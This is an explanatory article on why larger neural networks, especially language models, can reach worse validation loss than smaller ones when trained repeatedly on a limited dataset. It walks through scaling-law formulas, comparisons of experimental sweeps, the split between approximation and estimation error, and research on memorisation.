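# When larger models generalise worse: validation loss and parameter count under limited data

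## Parameters, tokens, epochs and validation loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers in small steps until the function's output is close to the right answer on a collection of examples. In a language model, the examples come from text. The input is a passage, and the output is a probability for each possible next word or word fragment.

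Larger networks usually predict better when they have enough training data for their size. On a fixed, limited dataset, adding parameters first lowers the error on new examples but can then raise it, so a network with ten times as many parameters can end up worse than the smaller one. Researchers disagree about how much of that rise is unavoidable and how much comes from training the larger network with unsuitable settings.

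### Size, data and error

The parameter count, N, is the number of trained weights in a network. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) approximate N for a transformer, the design behind most current language models, as 12 × layers × width². Twelve layers of width 768 therefore have about 85M weights. The formula leaves out the embedding table, which stores 768 numbers for each vocabulary entry and adds another 39M weights if the vocabulary has 50,257 entries.

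Papers differ on whether they include the embedding table in the parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues left it out, while Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted all parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) starts from this mismatch. The difference hardly matters in a large model, but in the smallest model that Chai and Xiong trained for *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), embeddings are 53% of the weights, so the model labelled 23M has about 49M parameters.

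A token is a word or a piece of one. The web corpus that Kaplan and colleagues used has 16.2B words, or 22.9B tokens. The number of unique tokens, U, is the size of the corpus with each token counted once, though the same sentence may still occur twice in it. An epoch is one pass over the whole training corpus, and the total tokens, D, are all those the network processes in training, including repeats. If R is the number of repetitions, which is epochs minus one, then D = U(1 + R). Five epochs over 100M unique tokens give R = 4 and D = 500M. Some papers use these letters differently. Chai and Xiong write R for the number of epochs, and Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, write D for unique examples and T for the total, so formulas from either paper need converting to the notation used here.

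Loss measures how badly the network predicts. At each position in a text, the network gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss there is −ln p. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69, 1/10 gives 2.30, and 1/100 gives 4.61. The average over many tokens is the loss in nats per token, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. Even a drop of 0.1 nats means that the geometric average of the probability given to the right token rises by about 10%. Some papers, including Chai and Xiong's, report bits per byte instead. One nat is 1.44 bits, but converting nats per token to bits per byte also requires the average number of bytes per token.

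Training loss is this average on the text used for training. Validation loss is the same average on text held out of training, such as the 660M tokens that Kaplan and colleagues set aside from their corpus. During the first epoch the two are nearly equal, because the network predicts each batch of text before training on it. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used smoothed training loss as their estimate of test loss. From the second epoch on, training loss is no longer a valid estimate, because the network has already trained on every passage.

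A model overfits when further fitting of the training data makes its predictions on held-out data worse. A wide gap between training and validation loss does not by itself prove overfitting. Suppose a model has a training loss of 3.5 and a validation loss of 3.7 after four epochs, 3.0 and 3.6 after eight, and 2.2 and 3.9 after sixteen. Between four and eight epochs the gap widens, but validation loss falls, so the extra training helps. Somewhere between eight and sixteen epochs, validation loss starts to rise and more training stops helping.

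Regularisation is any change to training that limits how closely a model fits its training data. The most common kind in language models is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With a learning rate (the size of the update steps) of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the decay multiplies every weight by 0.9999 at each step, so a weight drifts toward zero unless the training examples keep restoring it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) treats 0.1 as the standard strength and 1.0 as a strong one.

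Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) with the lowest validation loss instead of the last one. In the invented run above, if those were the only checkpoints, it would keep the one from epoch eight. Papers differ on whether they use it. Bryant and Liu fit their formula to the lowest validation loss during a run, while Lovelace and colleagues report the loss at the end. Bryant and Liu would therefore record the invented run's loss as 3.6, and Lovelace and colleagues would record it as 3.9.

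### The Chinchilla law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from parameters and data. Developers use scaling laws to forecast the loss of a large run from smaller ones. The simplest law in Kaplan and colleagues' paper uses only the parameter count, N. When data is ample, each doubling of N multiplies the loss by about 0.95.

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 language models with 70M to more than 16B parameters on 5B to 500B tokens. It goes by the name of Chinchilla, the 70B model they trained to test their predictions:

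L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and E, A, B, α and β are positive constants that come from the fit.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because the next token in a text is rarely certain. A/N^α is the loss added by limited model size, which is the gap between the ideal predictor and the best possible network with N parameters. B/D^β is the loss added by limited training. A real network gets a finite number of update steps on a finite sample of text, so it performs worse than the best network of its size.

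Only the term A/N^α depends on N, so with D fixed, the derivative of the loss with respect to N is −αA/N^(α+1). For any positive constants, this is negative at every N, so the predicted loss never rises as parameters are added. It falls more and more slowly toward a floor of E + B/D^β.

Hoffmann and colleagues built this property into their formula rather than finding it in their data. In their derivation, the extra loss from limited training could depend on both N and D. They dropped N from that term because theoretical convergence rates for this kind of training do not depend on the number of parameters, and they assumed a single epoch throughout. The simplification works well for runs on fresh text, but it may not hold for a network that trains on the same text ten times.

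Numbers make the shape clearer. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, refitted the law for C4, a public corpus of cleaned web pages, and obtained E = 1.87, A = 521 and B = 1488, with 0.353 for both exponents. They tied the exponents together because Hoffmann and colleagues had found that, on C4, parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. For one epoch over 100M tokens the law gives these losses:

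| N | E | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7M | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 6.10 |
| 200M | 1.87 | 0.61 | 2.23 | 4.71 |
| 2B | 1.87 | 0.27 | 2.23 | 4.37 |
| no limit | 1.87 | 0 | 2.23 | 4.10 |

The smallest of these sizes, 7M parameters, is roughly what Muennighoff and colleagues give as compute-optimal for 100M tokens. Increasing the size to 200M parameters lowers the loss by 1.4 nats, and the next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.34. Any further increase, however large, can lower it by at most another 0.27, because the shortage of text accounts for 2.23 nats of the total.

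The absolute figures may be inaccurate, since 100M tokens is a fiftieth of the smallest amount in Hoffmann and colleagues' main set of runs. The direction of the curve does not depend on those figures, but experiments contradict it, because measured loss on small corpora can fall and then rise as N grows.

### Three curves that turn upward

Loss curves that fall and then rise are common in this literature, and three different experiments produce them. A report that a bigger model did worse may be based on any of the three.

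Every run on a fixed-compute curve, or isoFLOP curve, uses the same amount of arithmetic. The usual estimate of training compute, C ≈ 6ND, comes from Kaplan and colleagues. To make a prediction, the network uses each of its N weights in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2N operations. Working out how to change the weights takes about twice as many operations, adding another 4N. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the estimate against a detailed count for models from 73M to 6.8B parameters and found that the two agreed to within about 10%.

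If C is constant, then D = C/(6N), so a model ten times larger gets a tenth of the tokens. The term A/N^α is large when the model is too small, and B/D^β is large when it is too large, so loss reaches a minimum at a size in between. With D fixed, the same law predicts that loss always falls as N grows. The table shows both cases using the C4 coefficients. The two middle columns are for a budget of 6 × 10^18 operations, and the last is for 4.4B tokens at every model size.

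| N | Tokens at fixed compute | Loss at fixed compute | Loss at fixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20M | 50B | 3.50 | 3.84 |
| 225M | 4.4B | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| 2B | 500M | 3.41 | 2.73 |

At equal compute, the 2B model has a higher validation loss than the 225M model because it processes 500M tokens instead of 4.4B. When trained on the same 4.4B tokens, the 2B model's loss is 0.3 nats lower than the 225M model's, but training takes about nine times the compute.

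Hoffmann and colleagues measured loss against parameter count at nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and found a clear minimum at each. In their most famous comparison, also at similar compute, the 70B-parameter Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier 280B model Gopher after training on four times as much text. This result shows that Gopher had too little text for its size, but not that the extra 210B parameters did any harm.

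A fixed-data curve plots loss against N when every model trains on the same corpus. It is the relevant curve for someone who has a given body of text and must choose a model size. Compute varies along this curve, because a larger model takes more compute to train for the same number of epochs. If the curve rises, larger models predict worse despite using more compute on the same text, and the Chinchilla law has no term that could account for this.

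The remaining curve plots loss against epochs for a network of one size. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) plotted this curve and a fixed-data curve for the same 200M tokens of web text. For the epoch curve, they trained 300M-parameter models for more and more epochs. For the fixed-data curve, they raised N and searched for the best epoch count and learning rate at each size. Loss eventually rose on both curves.

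Early stopping avoids a rise in validation loss along the epoch curve by keeping the best checkpoint. It may not prevent a rise along the fixed-data curve, because a large model's best checkpoint may still be worse than a small model's.

The epoch curve and the fixed-data curve are easy to confuse when a study trains every model size for the same number of epochs. In Chai and Xiong's runs on a fixed corpus, loss was lowest at about 15 epochs for a 127M model and at about 4 for a 2B model. If a study trained both for 15 epochs, the 2B model would be well past its best point, and a reader could attribute the rise in its loss to too many parameters instead of too many epochs.

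An epoch curve taken from a single long run can make the earlier epochs look worse than they should. Most training recipes lower the learning rate gradually toward the planned end of the run, so a checkpoint from the middle has not had the final reduction. Hoffmann and colleagues found noticeably worse results when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. Separate runs for each number of epochs, each with its own schedule, give a fairer curve but take more compute.

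### Why the amount of data is often fixed

Text used to be plentiful relative to the compute available for training language models, but compute is growing much faster. Kim and colleagues cite growth rates of 3% a year for web text and fourfold a year for pre-training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year. Even at the fourfold rate, compute multiplies by about 1,000 in five years, while web text grows by 16%. Using that much more compute in the proportions of the Chinchilla law would require about 32 times as much text.

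Many corpora are already small. Muennighoff and colleagues chose 100M tokens for part of their work because that is the order of magnitude left for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering a multilingual web corpus. Lovelace and colleagues add mathematics and code as fields where far more compute is available than the data can make use of. In the sciences, each example can be hard to obtain. Bryant and Liu mention networks that imitate physical simulations, where every training example requires running a computationally intensive equation solver, and medical imaging, where experts have to label the pictures. A developer in one of these fields who has spare compute can use it for more parameters or more epochs, but validation loss may start to rise if either is increased far enough.

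## Experiments in which larger models did worse on the same data

A size sweep tests the effect of extra parameters only if the number of epochs, learning rate and amount of regularisation suit the larger models. The sweeps that found a rise in validation loss met these conditions to different degrees, and none met all of them. Some of the rises are clear, but one is only half a percent. In other sweeps, the loss only levelled off.

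### The data rule of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes on subsets of their web corpus, from about 22B tokens down to 22M. They used early stopping and gave every model 10% dropout, a form of regularisation that sets a random tenth of a network's internal values to zero at each training step.

They expected larger models to win on every subset, because they stopped early and trained all the models in the same way. The formula they fitted to the results has this expectation built in:

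L = [(6.4 × 10^13 / N)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10^13 / U]^0.103

As N grows, the first term shrinks toward zero, so the predicted loss falls toward a limit that depends only on U. The formula fit the runs closely, except those on 22M tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues used "overfitting" for the percentage by which a model's loss exceeds that of an equally large model with ample text. This percentage grows with N even while the loss itself falls, because a larger model would have gained more from the missing text. To keep the excess negligible, they proposed a rule:

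U ≥ 5,000 × N^0.74

The constant comes from the paper's estimate that the loss varies by about 0.02 between random seeds. In the formula, an excess of 2% means the data term is about 21% of the size term, since 1.21^0.103 is about 1.02. Solving for U gives a multiplier of a little over 5,000. Under this rule, a model eight times larger needs about five times the text. A corpus of 22B tokens is enough for about 1B parameters, and one of 200M tokens is enough for only about 1.7M.

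The rule gives 1.7M parameters as the size at which a shortage of text begins to noticeably raise the loss, but the best size for 200M tokens is much larger. With the same constants, the formula gives a loss of 3.85 at 1.7M parameters and 3.27 at 300M, so the larger model should predict much better despite being about 180 times over the limit. Kaplan and colleagues also cautioned that they had not adjusted dropout to the size of the model or the corpus.

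In the caption to their plot of loss against N, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that performance on a small fixed corpus "stops improving" as N increases, and their discussion of the results mentions no rise in loss. Muennighoff and colleagues cite these runs as showing something stronger, that too many parameters can raise the loss even with early stopping, and Kim and colleagues do the same. If the loss did rise, it was most likely on the 22M-token subset, where the formula from Kaplan and colleagues fits badly. A rise there would be weak evidence for a general claim.

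Kim and colleagues also call these runs single-pass, which cannot be right for the small subsets. Each update used about 524,000 tokens, so a 22M-token subset ran out after about 40 updates, while the learning rate took 3,000 updates to reach its peak. A full-length run of 250,000 updates would have gone through the whole corpus almost six times.

### Repeated web text

Muennighoff and colleagues found that validation loss can rise with model size. They trained 93 models, ranging from about 7M to 7B parameters, on the same 100M tokens of C4 for between one and more than a thousand epochs. Each run had its own learning-rate schedule. They did not use early stopping, because they wanted to see how far overfitting would go, and they recorded the loss at the end of each run.

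A 7M model trained for one epoch, the compute-optimal choice for this corpus, had a loss of 8.10, two nats above the Chinchilla law's prediction. The lowest loss in the grid was 3.72, at roughly 140M to 420M parameters and 20 to 60 epochs, or about 20 to 60 times the compute-optimal value of each. Increasing either the parameter count or the number of epochs further eventually raised the loss. Smaller grids on larger corpora gave similar results. With 400M tokens and 34 models, the loss fell from 6.10 for the compute-optimal model to 3.26 for the best one, and with 1.5B tokens and 37 models it fell from 4.36 to 2.86.

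The rise therefore starts far above the sizes that a developer following Chinchilla's proportions would try. The grid varies epochs as well as parameters, so each size can be compared near its own best epoch count, which largely makes up for the lack of early stopping. The other training settings are a weaker point, because Muennighoff and colleagues based them on earlier studies that had trained mostly on fresh text.

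Hidden duplicates were another possible problem, since repeated passages reduce the amount of distinct text in a corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore also trained 146M-parameter models on a deduplicated version. Loss was lowest at 59 epochs with both versions, so duplicates did not determine when loss began to rise, at least at that model size.

Kim and colleagues gave large models a fairer run in their standard recipe. They used 200M tokens of web text and four model sizes, with weight decay at the usual 0.1. For each size they searched for the best learning rate and epoch count, changing one setting at a time until no neighbouring value gave a lower loss. The steps were coarse: a factor of about three for the learning rate and two for the epochs. Each run had a full learning-rate schedule, and they recorded the loss at its end. The search gave these settings:

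| Parameters | Layers × width | Best learning rate | Best epoch count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 6 × 512 | 0.003 | 8 |
| 300M | 12 × 768 | 0.001 | 8 |
| 600M | 24 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 4 |
| 1.4B | 16 × 2,048 | 0.0003 | 4 |

Loss was lowest at 600M parameters, at 3.75. It improved by less than 0.1 nats across the whole range from 150M to 1.4B, so the curve was nearly flat before loss began to rise. The best size had about three parameters per token, which is close to the best region in Muennighoff and colleagues' grid, 1.4 to 4.2 parameters per token, although the two teams used different web corpora and recipes.

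In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the losses of the 600M and 1.4B models were within only about 0.02 nats of each other. They also trained five 300M models with stronger regularisation, differing only in their random seeds, and found a standard deviation of 0.008. If the same spread applies here, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.012, and a gap of 0.02 could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation because the 600M model also had the lower loss on three larger corpora, of up to 1.6B tokens. If the two sizes performed equally well, the 600M model would have the lower loss in all four comparisons about one time in sixteen.

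The table also shows that the 1.4B model has fewer layers than the 600M model, because Kim and colleagues used presets in their software and noticed the odd shape only after most of the runs had finished. Kaplan and colleagues had found that shape has little effect, changing the loss by a few percent. But the gap in loss between the 600M and 1.4B models is only about half a percent, so shape alone could account for it.

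There is, however, some direct evidence of overfitting. When Kim and colleagues trained every model for four epochs, training loss fell steadily as the models grew, but validation loss rose at the top of the size range. A model that was learning badly because of its shape would be expected to have a worse training loss too. Under this recipe, validation loss seems to level off at around 600M parameters and may rise slightly after that. They got a different curve when they also tuned weight decay.

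Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a far larger set of runs in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*. The diffusion language models they studied learn to fill in tokens hidden at random positions in a passage, rather than to predict the next token. Their loss is an upper bound on the usual one, so its absolute values cannot be compared with those of ordinary language models, though the shape of the curve can.

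Ni and colleagues trained models on C4 text in more than 20,000 runs, varying parameter count, corpus size and epochs. For a fixed corpus, the final validation loss fell and then rose as the models grew, though in a minority of runs it then fell again. The lowest loss that each size reached at any epoch count also fell and then rose, so the pattern does not come from training every size for the same number of epochs. Smaller models and models with more unique text could train for more epochs before overfitting. The fitted formula puts the best size for 100M tokens at 95M parameters, but compared with the actual runs, it tended to underestimate the best size and overestimate the best number of epochs.

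This sweep used the same peak learning rate, 0.0002, for every model size and never lowered it toward the end of training. The shared rate probably favoured the large models, so it is unlikely to explain why they did worse. Kim and colleagues' best rates for ordinary language models were all higher than 0.0002, and highest for the smallest models. Ni and colleagues found that learning-rate practice carries over from ordinary to diffusion models, so the small models were probably further from their best rate than the large ones. The effect of not lowering the rate is harder to judge, since it may have hurt some sizes more than others.

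### A rise within a single epoch

Validation loss can rise with model size even when no text is repeated. In a separate test, Muennighoff and colleagues trained models on 100M tokens for one epoch. Models with more than 2B parameters ended with a significantly higher validation loss than those with 200M to 1B, whereas the Chinchilla law predicts that the larger models would have a lower loss.

This rise looks more like poor learning than ordinary overfitting. Training and validation loss stay close together during a first epoch, so the large models must also have done worse on the training text when they first processed it.

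Muennighoff and colleagues suspected that their settings were the cause, so they repeated the test with µP (maximal update parametrisation). µP scales the initial weights and learning rates with a network's width, so that settings tuned on a small model carry over to a large one. To their surprise, µP gave higher losses than their default settings, and the models above 2B parameters still did worse than the smaller ones.

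Other settings might have worked even though µP did not. Kim and colleagues report that a different way of setting the initial weights beats µP in their own software. µP also does not adjust dropout, and Muennighoff and colleagues thought that this kind of explicit regularisation was what the large models lacked.

They conjectured that with the best possible regularisation, extra parameters would never hurt and the loss would plateau. They argued that regularisation limits what a model can do with its weights, and in the extreme could remove the surplus weights altogether, leaving the smaller model with the same loss as before. The best possible regularisation would therefore make the larger model at least as good as the smaller one.

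This is hard to dispute as a statement about what is possible, but it does not show that dropout or weight decay, at any strength a developer might try, would get a large network to that point. Muennighoff and colleagues varied neither in their µP test. They still chose a formula in which loss levels off and never rises. They also gave a practical reason for this choice, which was that predicting how far the loss will rise has little use because anyone who sees it rise can stop training earlier or use fewer parameters.

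Ni and colleagues call this a critical flaw, because measured losses do rise. Bryant and Liu likewise chose a formula in which the best achievable loss on a finite dataset gets worse beyond some model size. But they state that their fitted constants hold only for one training recipe, including its regularisation. Loss can rise with model size under a fixed recipe and still plateau under the best one. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a formula should describe a fixed recipe or the best one, and measurements with a fixed recipe cannot show whether loss plateaus under the best one.

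### Image classification, fluid flow and particle physics

Small networks can be trained on small datasets many times, which removes the doubt about random seeds. Bryant and Liu did this with MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Their networks had two hidden layers and between 13,000 and 74M parameters. They trained each network on ten subsets, from 10 images to the full 60,000, and averaged the results over ten seeds. On the full set, the longest runs processed a million images, or about 17 epochs.

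Larger networks overfitted on these data. With all 60,000 images, the best size was around 250,000 parameters, and networks up to 300 times larger did worse. Bryant and Liu recorded the lowest validation loss during each run, so neither stopping training too late nor an unlucky random seed explains the result.

The training recipe might explain why the wider networks did worse. These runs used no weight decay, and every network, with layers from 16 to 8,192 units wide, trained at a constant learning rate of 0.003. In Kim and colleagues' search, the best learning rate fell by a factor of ten between 150M and 1.4B parameters. If wide MNIST networks also need a lower rate, some of the rise in loss comes from the learning rate rather than the number of parameters.

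Bryant and Liu ran three more sweeps, with one seed each and with some weight decay in all of them:

- On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained image classifiers with 84,000 to 7.5M parameters on 500 to 50,000 images.
- On simulations of fluid flowing through porous material, they trained networks with about 90,000 to 3.2M parameters to predict the pressure at each point, from 10 to 9,000 examples.
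- On TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories, they trained language models with 344,000 to 28.8M parameters on 10,000 to 500M tokens.

The fitted formula includes a penalty term that can grow with parameter count. Ten times the parameters multiply this term by about 1.28 for both image classification datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-100, and by 1.08 for the simple stories in TinyStories. In the fit for fluid flow, the term does not grow.

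These cases do not divide cleanly by whether they used weight decay, because CIFAR-100 had it and still resembles MNIST, which did not. However, the sweeps used different weight decay strengths and different optimisers, and the same nominal strength may not have the same effect under each optimiser. The CIFAR-100 estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval for the multiplier of about 1.06 to 1.40.

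A clear example of levelling off comes from particle physics. High-energy proton collisions produce narrow sprays of particles called jets, and physicists want to know which kind of particle started each one. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to sort simulated jets into ten classes. They used between 1,000 and 1M jets, repeated over many epochs, and varied the network's width from 4 to 512, or roughly 1,000 to 13M parameters. They regularised lightly, with 1% dropout and a weight decay of 0.01, and used a learning rate of 0.0001 for every network size.

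Vigl and colleagues sorted their runs by how the validation loss behaved over long training. It levelled off in small models and eventually rose in large ones. The model size separating the two groups grew roughly as the square root of the dataset size, so with 100 times as many jets it was about nine times larger. Above that size, the lowest validation loss in each run was about the same for all models, so extra parameters neither helped nor visibly hurt.

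This plateau probably depends on early stopping, because the large models' loss sometimes began to rise after only a few passes over the data. But larger MNIST networks did worse even with early stopping. The jet models differed from the MNIST networks in architecture and regularisation, and their learning rate was thirty times lower. No experiment has yet changed these factors one at a time between the two tasks.

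### The sweeps side by side

In the table, "best" means the lowest validation loss during a run and "final" means the loss at its end.

| Sweep | Unique data | Parameters | Epochs | Recipe | Loss recorded | Result as N grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 22M to 22B tokens | up to 1.5B | until loss stopped falling | 10% dropout at every size | best | levelled off |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, repeated text | 100M tokens | 7M to 7B | 1 to over 1,000 | settings from earlier work | final | fell, then rose |
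| Muennighoff and colleagues, one epoch | 100M tokens | 200M to over 2B | 1 | default settings, then µP | final | rose above 2B with both |
| Kim and colleagues, standard recipe | 200M tokens | 150M to 1.4B | 4 or 8, tuned | weight decay 0.1, learning rate tuned | final | nearly flat, then up by about 0.02 nats |
| Ni and colleagues | several subsets of C4 | varied | varied | one learning rate, never lowered | final | fell, then rose; a minority fell again |
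| Bryant and Liu, MNIST | 10 to 60,000 images | 13,000 to 74M | about 17 on the full set | no weight decay, constant learning rate | best | fell, then rose |
| Vigl and colleagues | 1,000 to 1M jets | about 1,000 to 13M | until loss stopped falling | 1% dropout, weight decay 0.01 | best | levelled off |

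## Why extra parameters raise the loss when data repeats

Extra parameters let a network represent the general patterns of a language more closely, which lowers validation loss, but they also let it fit quirks of its training sample, which raises the loss. Repeated passes over the same text, like extra parameters, increase how much the network fits.

### Approximation error and estimation error

Statisticians split the gap between a model's loss and that of an ideal predictor into two parts. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) gives the version by Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet, which in the notation used here is:

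L − E = [L_best(N) − E] + [L − L_best(N)]

E is again the ideal predictor's loss, and L_best(N) is the lowest loss on new text that any setting of the N weights could reach. The first bracket is the approximation error, which cannot rise with N as long as the larger network can compute every function the smaller one can.

The second bracket is the estimation error. Training selects weights by how well they fit a finite sample, and the weights that fit it best are rarely the ones that predict new text best. Estimation error usually grows with N, because a model with more weights can fit more of the chance patterns in the sample. Validation loss rises with N wherever estimation error grows faster than approximation error falls.

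Textbooks often describe the same tradeoff as one between bias and variance. The terms are similar but not interchangeable, because bias and variance are defined using the average prediction over many possible training samples, while approximation error is defined using the best network of a given size.

Approximation error does not depend on the corpus, so training the same network on corpora of different sizes shows how estimation error changes. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models of 72M to 1.4B parameters on 100M to 400M unique tokens, tuning the number of epochs, learning rate and weight decay for each combination. By the formula they fitted, training on 100M tokens instead of 400M raises the loss by 0.26 nats at 72M parameters and by 0.44 at 1.4B. However, estimation error can grow with model size without raising the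 total loss. The 1.4B model still had the lowest loss on 100M tokens, because its approximation error had fallen by more than its estimation error had risen.

### The classical cost of a parameter

Suppose a simple model with k parameters is fitted to n independent samples by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameter setting with the lowest training loss. If some setting describes the data exactly, the expected estimation error is about k/(2n) nats. *Statistical models, likelihood, penalized likelihood and hierarchical likelihood* (2008) gives this result and a more general form for models that cannot describe the data exactly.

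The formula follows from the shape of the loss near its minimum. If a parameter is off by δ, the loss on new data rises by about ½λδ², where λ is the curvature of the loss. Higher curvature lets the data determine the parameter more precisely, so fitting to n samples leaves an error with variance 1/(nλ). The average increase in loss is therefore ½λ × 1/(nλ), or 1/(2n). The curvature cancels, so every parameter adds the same amount. Fitting k parameters also lowers the training loss by about k/(2n), so the gap between training and validation loss is about k/n.

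A loaded die has six probabilities that sum to one, so only five are free (k = 5). Estimating them from n = 100 rolls raises the expected loss on new rolls by about k/2n = 5/200, or 0.025 nats per roll. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) proves the limit behind this estimate for any fixed number of outcomes as n goes to infinity.

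The formula is accurate only when there are many samples per parameter. For example, a table of probabilities for every pair of tokens in a vocabulary of 50,257 has about 2.5B free entries. With 200M tokens of text, the formula gives 6.3 nats, but the true value is infinite because maximum likelihood assigns probability zero to every pair missing from the sample.

Setting k = N and n = U gives a naive estimate for a neural network, which is 3.5 nats for 1.4B parameters and 200M tokens. The table adds this estimate to the size term A/N^α from the C4 fit, for a corpus of 200M tokens.

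| N | Approximation error, A/N^α | Naive estimation error, N/(2U) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20M | 1.38 | 0.05 | 1.43 |
| 100M | 0.78 | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| 600M | 0.42 | 1.50 | 1.92 |
| 1.4B | 0.31 | 3.50 | 3.81 |

The sum falls and then rises, as some measured curves do, but the scale is wrong. Between 600M and 1.4B parameters it rises by 1.9 nats, while Kim and colleagues measured a rise of about 0.02 on 200M tokens. Their 1.4B model had a total loss of about 3.77, so if 3.5 nats of that were estimation error, less than 0.3 would remain for everything else, including the inherent unpredictability of text, estimated at 1.87 in the C4 fit. Tokens in running text are also not independent, which would raise the naive figure further.

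Training for too long can raise the loss by more than 0.02 nats, though by much less than the formula suggests. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 520M model trained on mathematical text had a loss 0.52 nats higher after 16 passes than after 8. This difference was measured on six pairs of runs, and six new pairs gave 0.51 nats.

### How much a trained network has fitted

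The naive estimate fails because N counts all of a network's weights, which can exceed the number of independent quantities the network has learned from the sample. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) gives the extreme case of a model whose prediction is the sum of its parameters. Even if the model has a thousand parameters, the data can determine only their sum.

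They also prove a more general result for linear models. With k parameters and n data points, where n is smaller than k, the data determine at most n directions in the space of parameters. In the other k − n directions the data leave the weights as uncertain as they were before training. To count the directions that matter, Maddox and colleagues use a quantity called effective dimensionality:

N_eff = Σ λ_i / (λ_i + z)

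Here λ_i is the curvature of the training loss in direction i, and z is a positive constant that acts as the strength of regularisation. A direction counts as about one parameter if λ_i is far above z, and as almost none if λ_i is far below z. A model with four parameters and curvatures of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01 has an effective dimensionality of 2.4 if z = 1 and 1.5 if z = 10.

Training length works in a similar way. In linear regression, t steps of gradient descent with learning rate η cover a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)^t of the distance to the best fit in a direction with curvature λ. In the four-parameter example, with a learning rate of 0.005, these fractions add up to 2.4 after 100 steps and 3.0 after 1,000. Steep directions fit almost at once and shallow ones slowly, so further epochs, which add steps but no samples, fit more of the shallow directions to the same data.

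For neural networks, effective dimensionality is a useful indicator but not an exact count. Maddox and colleagues measured it in image classifiers of different widths trained on CIFAR-100. Among networks wide enough to reach almost zero training loss, the wider ones had lower effective dimensionality and lower test loss. But rescaling a network's weights can change its effective dimensionality without changing any of its predictions, so the measure is only suitable for comparing networks of the same design.

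Xu and colleagues trained a 257M-parameter network on 100M tokens and got a loss of 3.88 with the usual weight decay of 0.1. Retuning the weight decay, learning rate and epoch count lowered the loss to 3.42. Both networks had the same architecture and therefore the same approximation error, so the whole 0.46-nat difference came from how they were trained.

### What repetition does to a token

Suppose a corpus contains the sentence "The library on Kestrel Street opened in 1937", with the year as a single token. On the first pass, the network's loss on the year is a fair sample of its loss on new text. If the network assigns equal probability to each of 100 plausible years, that loss is 4.61 nats.

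The update that follows raises the probability of 1937 in this context. Part of the change is useful elsewhere, because a year often follows "opened in". The rest links 1937 to Kestrel Street, which helps only with this sentence. After several passes, the network has learned nearly all it can about where years occur, but it can still lower its training loss by strengthening this link. If the probability of 1937 reaches 0.9, the training loss on that token is 0.11 nats, but new sentences about other libraries are no easier to predict.

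This explains a gap between training and validation loss, but validation loss rises only if the stored detail also affects predictions in other contexts, which is called interference. Suppose the network now gives 1937 a probability of 0.5 for every library. The other 99 years share the remaining 0.5, and the average loss on new libraries rises from 4.61 to 5.24 nats.

Larger models store such details in fewer passes. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models of 125M to 13B parameters on WikiText-103, which has about 103M tokens of Wikipedia text. They counted a token as memorised if the model's top prediction in its training context was correct. Larger models needed fewer passes to memorise 90% of the tokens, even when all sizes used the same learning rate. The models memorised nouns and numbers first, and a 125M model memorised faster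 when the researchers put a unique number in front of every training passage. Both findings fit the idea that nouns and numbers help a network tell one passage from another.

A model's top guess can also be correct without the model having memorised the text. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) avoids this problem by comparing models that had a given text in their training data with models that did not. The difference grew with the number of epochs, but not equally for all texts. On a corpus of news articles, it never exceeded 0.2 for 85% of the examples, while a growing number of the others had much larger differences.

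*Democratizing AI* (2025) reports a sharper contrast between sizes in existing models trained further on 200 documents. After six passes, models of 1B to 13B parameters had memorised less than 1% of the documents on average, while the 70B versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had memorised 47% and 67%. A 405B model memorised more slowly than the 70B models, probably because the training settings, which also affect memorisation, were the same for every size.

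In Chai and Xiong's runs on 1B unique tokens, where larger models reached their lowest validation loss earlier, the minima from 127M to 2B parameters roughly follow a formula:

best number of epochs ≈ 4.5 × (U/N)^0.51

Quadrupling the parameters thus roughly halves the best number of epochs. Their models with 14M to 59M parameters showed no clear rise in loss within 64 epochs, while the 1B and 2B models had a higher loss after 32 epochs than after one.

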